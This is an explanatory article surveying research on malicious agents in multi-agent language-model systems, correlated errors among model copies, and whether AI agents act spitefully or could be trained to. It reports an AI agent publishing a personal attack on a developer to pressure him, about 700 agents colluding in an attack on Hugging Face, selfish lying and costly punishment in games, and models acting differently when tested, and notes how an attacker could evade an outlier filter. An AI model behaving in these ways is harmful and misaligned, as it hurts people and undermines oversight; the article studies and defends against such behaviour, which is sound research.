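Suppose four honest agents report 20, 21, 22 and 23, and a malicious one reports 50. The average is 27.2, which is higher than any honest report. Dropping the highest and lowest reports leaves 21, 22 and 23, which average 22.

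The filter works even if the malicious agent tells different agents different things. If it reports 50 to Ruth and 0 to Omar and they take plain averages, Ruth gets 27.2 and Omar gets 17.2, and the malicious agent can recreate this gap of 10 in every round. With the filter, Ruth gets 22 and Omar gets 21, the average of 20, 21 and 22. The honest agents started out up to 3 apart and are now at most 1 apart. Each further round shrinks the largest possible gap to a third, so they soon agree for practical purposes.

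Language models don't necessarily take averages, so Anand and Pappas tested whether the filter would help them agree too. They used 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a model even smaller than the two Berdoz and colleagues used. Each agent saw the filtered numbers and chose a new number. Without the filter, the groups agreed less often as malicious agents joined, even when well under a third of the agents were malicious. With the filter, they agreed in nearly 100% of runs. In one set of ten runs, two malicious agents cut the success rate to 10%, and the filter restored it to 100%.

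Designers don't need to know the exact number of malicious agents. When no agents were malicious but the filter still removed the six highest and six lowest numbers, agreement rose from 60% to 100%, probably because the remaining numbers were so similar that the agents had little to disagree about.

The filter worked even when more than a third of the agents were malicious, but mainly because of how the attackers behaved. They were instructed to push toward the top or bottom of the range, where the filter removes values, and they didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade it by staying within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

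Discarding outliers can also exclude the input of an honest agent who knows something the others don't. Anthropic tested groups of four in which the facts everyone shared pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known to only one member pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

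### Judging answers instead of trusting confidence

Most of what AI agents discuss has no highest or lowest value, but when a question has a right answer, an honest agent can try to check what it hears. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven agents solving school mathematics problems often stayed reliable with more than a third of their members malicious, and in some cases with six out of seven. These results are consistent with the 3f + 1 bound, because the bound applies when a general can't tell whether a reported order is true, and an agent that can do the arithmetic can check an answer itself.

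The same paper proposed giving more weight to answers whose senders were more confident. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that a malicious agent can simply claim to be certain, and that the earlier test used only ten hand-picked problems. In their alternative, the receiver judges:

1. Each agent answers the question and rates its own answer.
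2. The agents exchange answers, and each rates the answers it receives.
3. Each agent discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-rated answers, as long as it rates them below its own.
4. It revises its answer using the ones that remain, and the process repeats.

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven agents over six rounds. The malicious agents gave a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence. The table shows how often most of the honest agents ended with the right answer. The ranges cover different ways of connecting the agents.

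| Questions and strongest model | Malicious agents | Sender states confidence | Receiver judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 1 | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| A mathematics competition, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

In the competition test, however, each of the four honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, so their final accuracy of 93% was a drop from 100%. They would have done better by ignoring the other agents. On the other mathematics problems, the stronger agents stayed about as accurate as they had been, while the two weaker ones improved from about 24% to 33% on average. The method therefore mostly keeps discussion from doing harm, and weaker agents gain some accuracy.

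Receivers also have to judge answers well. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and keep its own mistake. They tested only one kind of attack, and an attacker who argued convincingly for a wrong answer might do better than one who repeated a weak model's errors.

### Do the classical guarantees carry over?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls the classical Byzantine guarantees "inapplicable" to networks of language-model agents. Two reasons are that these agents are partly random and hard to inspect, and that the number of malicious agents can grow while the system is running.

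The first reason is only partly right. A Byzantine protocol can work even when faulty participants behave randomly. But honest participants may not follow the rules if they are language models with only a written instruction to reach agreement. Anand and Pappas attribute the failures they saw without filtering to this, and note that it doesn't contradict the theory. Honest machines are still guaranteed to record the same decision if ordinary software counts the votes and enforces the protocol, and the model only supplies a proposal.

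That guarantee covers less than a user might hope. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) observes that classical protocols compare values that must match exactly, whereas language models rarely word the same plan in the same way. The system therefore needs a way to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and a language model used for this can be wrong. Agreement also does not make an answer true. Some of the small models in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) confidently agreed on false claims, although the paper cautions that larger models may behave differently.

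Chu's second reason is that one compromised agent can pass harmful instructions to others in its ordinary messages. Chu cites an experiment in which a single manipulated image spread this way to more than a million agents. This reason is harder to answer than the first. Restoring replicas periodically, as Castro and Liskov's later system does, would help only if the harmful instructions spread slowly enough.

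### Copies that fail together

Agents can fail at the same time without infecting one another, because many groups consist of copies of one model, and copies tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 out of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their part of a software project. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication and no saboteur, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their scores.

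Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how much extra copies of a model protect against error. Three copies each tried to work out what a teammate was like from its behavior. With Claude Opus 5.5, each copy was wrong 11% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together about 0.15% of the time, but they were wrong together 9% of the time. When one copy was wrong, the other two usually were too. Copies of the weaker GPT-5.4-mini were each wrong 32% of the time, and all three were wrong together 16% of the time. The better model made about a third as many individual errors, but more than half as many joint ones.

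Whether shared errors harm a system depends on how it uses its agents. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20% of the time. If one is a backup for the other, the system fails only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with identical ones. If the system needs both to be right, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with identical ones. Shared errors harm Byzantine protocols as they do backups, because these protocols rely on most members being right when a few are wrong.

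Mixing models helps, though less than one might expect. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors on the same estimation question had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers can therefore overstate how independent a group is.

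Giving copies different roles is a less dependable remedy. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had copies of one model act as a skeptic, an advocate and an expert. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the roles and the questions.

Large groups of agents can also misbehave together outside such tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Byzantine protocol with 1,200 members can tolerate at most 399 faulty ones, and a decision needs 801 votes. If 700 members colluded, they could block every decision by not voting. They could also get two contradictory decisions approved by deceiving 101 honest members about each.

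## Do AI agents behave spitefully, and could training make them spiteful?

Researchers told the saboteurs in those experiments to do harm, so the results can't show whether a model would do so unprompted. An agent may also harm others without being told to, because the harm helps it reach some other goal. It is spiteful only if it wants others to lose and would give something up to make that happen.

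### Telling the cases apart

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular software library. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says an AI agent published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Shambaugh believes it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. If so, the harm was a means to an end, and the agent would have had no reason to continue if he had given in. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

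An experimenter can test why an agent harms others by changing one condition at a time, which a single incident can't show. An agent that was following an instruction to do harm should stop when the instruction is removed, and one that harmed others for some benefit should stop when the benefit is removed. A spiteful agent would continue, even at a loss to itself, until that loss exceeded its spite weight α times the damage it caused.

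Language models also make mistakes that can look like spite. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku played a prisoner's dilemma in Vietnamese with penalties a tenth of their usual size, and apparently tried to make the penalties as large as possible. An agent with a fixed α should make the same choices when every payoff is ten times larger, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the scale changed how often models cooperated, by amounts that depended on the model and the language. One test with one set of payoffs is therefore weak evidence of a preference. According to Anthropic, a model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

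### Punishing high contributors

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four language-model agents play the public goods game from the 16-city study, with the same punishment rules. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The slopes in the table show how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means that agents that contributed more received more punishment.

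| Model size (billions of parameters) | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low contributors, and the largest model did the reverse. The relationship between contribution and punishment also changed substantially when Teo called the deductions "fees" or "points" instead of "punishment". At every model size, agents contributed less when they could punish each other.

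Revenge doesn't explain the pattern. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and what it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, and two models targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Envy doesn't explain it either. Everyone receives the same amount from the common project, so the highest contributor has the least before any deductions.

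The punishment doesn't look like spite either, because the agents were still contributing 7.5 to 13.6 tokens in the last round. As in the experiments with people, a player spiteful enough to pay for deductions would punish everyone and contribute nothing.

Random choices would give slopes near zero, so the two models with steep first-round slopes were probably making a systematic error. Teo suggests that they reflexively picked out the most conspicuous contributor. They may simply have assigned large numbers to members listed with large numbers. An experimenter could check this by listing what each member kept rather than contributed. Because the slopes changed so much with model size and wording, Teo treats the pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

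### Punishing unfair divisions

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested punishment by a bystander. One player divided 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points could give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The main comparison was between 1,017 people and 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about as high for more unfair splits. Price generally affected the models' punishment less than people's, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it cost more.

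That jump is evidence against general spite. Punishing destroys 15 points after an equal split and 16 after a slightly unequal one, so if it costs 3 points, an observer with an α above 0.2 would punish in both cases. The models seem instead to have applied a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. It is less clear whether they wanted the offender to suffer. All except GPT-3.5 reported more positive feelings after punishing than after letting an unfair split stand, but such reports may only imitate what people say. Most of the models also punished considerably more when they first had to rate their emotions.

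### Has anyone run a money-burning test?

The closest published experiment is Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues' *neuralFOMO* (2025). Eight models chose among four ways of giving points to themselves and a peer. They could revise their choice after learning whether they were ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the peer had supposedly chosen. For one set of options, we can work out which spite weights would lead to each choice.

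| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer | Best choice when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B, giving up 1 point to make the peer lose 6, while justifying their choices in ethical terms. Llama 4 Maverick moved on to options that lowered its own score more and hurt the peer badly. With another set of options, Qwen3-30B gave up 4 points to lower the score of a peer that had just made an aggressive move.

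The experiment can't distinguish a preference for the peer's loss from an attempt to do well at the task. The instructions described the task as a 100-point evaluation, and the models were then told who was leading, so a model that treated it as a contest would choose D just to win. The models' choices would suggest a lot of spite if the points were money.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in games where players announce a move before making it. A lie is classed as selfish if it benefits the liar at the group's expense. In four-player games, the nine models' average rates of selfish lying ranged from 3% to 22%. Lies that lower both the liar's payoff and the group's welfare are classed as sabotage. Sabotage is closer to spite, but it would also include miscalculations and lies that helped the other players, such as one that lost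 the liar 2 points and gained the others 1 in total.

Nobody appears to have published a joy-of-destruction or money-burning experiment on the leading models of 2026. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used a design that would be simple to adapt for AI agents. Human participants received 40 tokens that they could spend on reducing other people's bonuses, and the instructions stated that nobody would gain from it. A version for AI agents would also need to vary the price, the wording and the size of the payoffs.

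Statistical methods can help separate preferences from mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a model's preferences together with its tendency to plan only one step ahead, repeat its last move or choose at random. The method can't yet detect general spite, because the weight on the other player's payoff can't go below zero. It allows a preference for inequality, but this differs from general spite because an agent with that preference would want a richer partner to get even richer.

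Abels and colleagues also found that preferences measured with standard choice tasks did not consistently predict how models behaved in social dilemmas. Even a clear money-burning result might therefore be weak evidence of how a model would behave in a negotiation.

### Four ways training could produce spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences", at least under some conditions. The definition includes vengefulness and hostility toward a particular group, but not punishment meant only to deter. The bystanders in the division experiment would therefore be spiteful if they valued the offender's loss for its own sake.

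Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might favor such a motive.

**Spite can win concessions.** Suppose two agents are dividing 10 points, and each gets 2 if they fight instead. A self-interested agent accepts any share above 2. A spiteful agent with α = 0.5 subtracts half the other's points from its own, so it values the fight at 2 − 1 = 1 and a share of 3 at 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. It would rather fight than take less than 4. A counterpart that knows this has to offer 4 to avoid a fight, so the spiteful agent earns more and training reinforces its spite. If the counterpart doesn't know, it may offer 3, and both end up with 2.

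**Harming others can raise an agent's score.** If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, as in evolutionary models that select for relative success, lowering a rival's score works as well as raising one's own. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are a subtler case. The other's payoff is always minus one's own, so a spiteful agent's utility is

own − α × (−own) = (1 + α) × own.

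Every value of α leads to the same choices, so training on these games alone can't favor self-interest over spite. The difference appears only when the agent later meets someone it could cooperate with.

**Agents can learn spite from people.** A model trained to imitate human behavior, or to satisfy human judges, may learn to retaliate even when it gains nothing.

**A willingness to punish defection can be useful but generalize badly.** Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a defection forever, as in grim trigger. If no agent defects during training, none carries out the punishment, so training never corrects it even if it is far too harsh.

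A reader's comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* pointed out that language model training did not yet include a phase of competition between agents. Some training now includes such competition. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a model on zero-sum games against copies of itself to improve its reasoning, and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains agents on conversation games that typically give a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

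### Why it matters, and what developers could change

Spite makes conflict more likely because it makes a fight less bad for the agent and a victory more rewarding. In the bargaining example, two self-interested agents can agree on any split from 2–8 to 8–2. If both have an α of 0.5, they can agree only on splits from 4–6 to 6–4, and if both have an α of 1, they can agree only on an equal split. Agents that are unsure what the other will accept are more likely to make incompatible demands when the range is narrow.

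Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents tend to preserve them. They hope that developers could make an AI less spiteful even if they failed to give it the goals they intended, though they are not confident that this is possible. Their proposals include:

- judging agents that interact in training by their own scores, not by how they rank against one another
- giving agents some reward for benefiting others
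- replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills
- filtering spiteful examples out of human data, and telling human demonstrators what to avoid
- searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalizing spiteful responses to them

These changes could also stop agents from punishing uncooperative behavior, which they sometimes need to do. Developers would need a test that distinguishes deterrence from spite, and Macé and colleagues say such tests still need work.

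### Would a less spiteful AI be easier to exploit?

If the agent in the bargaining example stopped being spiteful and its counterpart knew, the counterpart could offer it a little over 2 points instead of 4. Macé and colleagues accept this risk of a worse deal but expect it to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful an AI is or may have committed to their demands beforehand. Reducing spite also matters most when developers have failed to give the AI the goals they wanted, and in that case the AI that gets a worse deal doesn't share human values. They conclude that reducing spite is "moderately more likely" to do good than harm.

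The claim that others won't react much to an AI's spite is hard to reconcile with the first training route, which works only if others notice the spite and give way. Both could be true if agents can recognize spite in one another more easily during training than after release. Otherwise, a developer who relies on that claim should also worry less about training producing spite as a way to win concessions.

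An agent can also resist exploitation without being generally spiteful. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several models with the usual method of rewarding each agent for its own payoff. The agents became greedy in all three games tested, and some learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which was too cooperative. A second method, Advantage Alignment, made an agent more likely to help its partner when the agent had recently been doing well, and to hurt its partner when the agent had been doing badly. The resulting agents cooperated with each other, punished greedy partners and were not exploited by an agent that trained against them. The experiment didn't test whether such an agent would also give up some of its own payoff to hurt someone who could no longer affect it, which would be a sign of vengefulness.

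### What experiments have tested since 2023

Narrow training can change how a model treats others in unrelated tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish when dividing money and in other tests of social preferences. This supports the general worry that training can make models treat others worse, but the model became selfish rather than spiteful.

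In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used narrow training to produce antisocial behavior modeled on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In people, spitefulness is strongly correlated with psychopathy (0.74), according to a 2018 study cited in the comments on the 2023 post. The two traits may not be correlated in language models, because the correlation in people may come from causes that models don't share.

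The proposal to stop rewarding relative performance still lacks a direct test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict among the questions that remain "largely unanswered". A researcher could train one copy of a model on its own score and another on its lead over a rival, in games where both players can gain, then test whether each copy would give up 1 point to destroy 5 points belonging to a harmless stranger.
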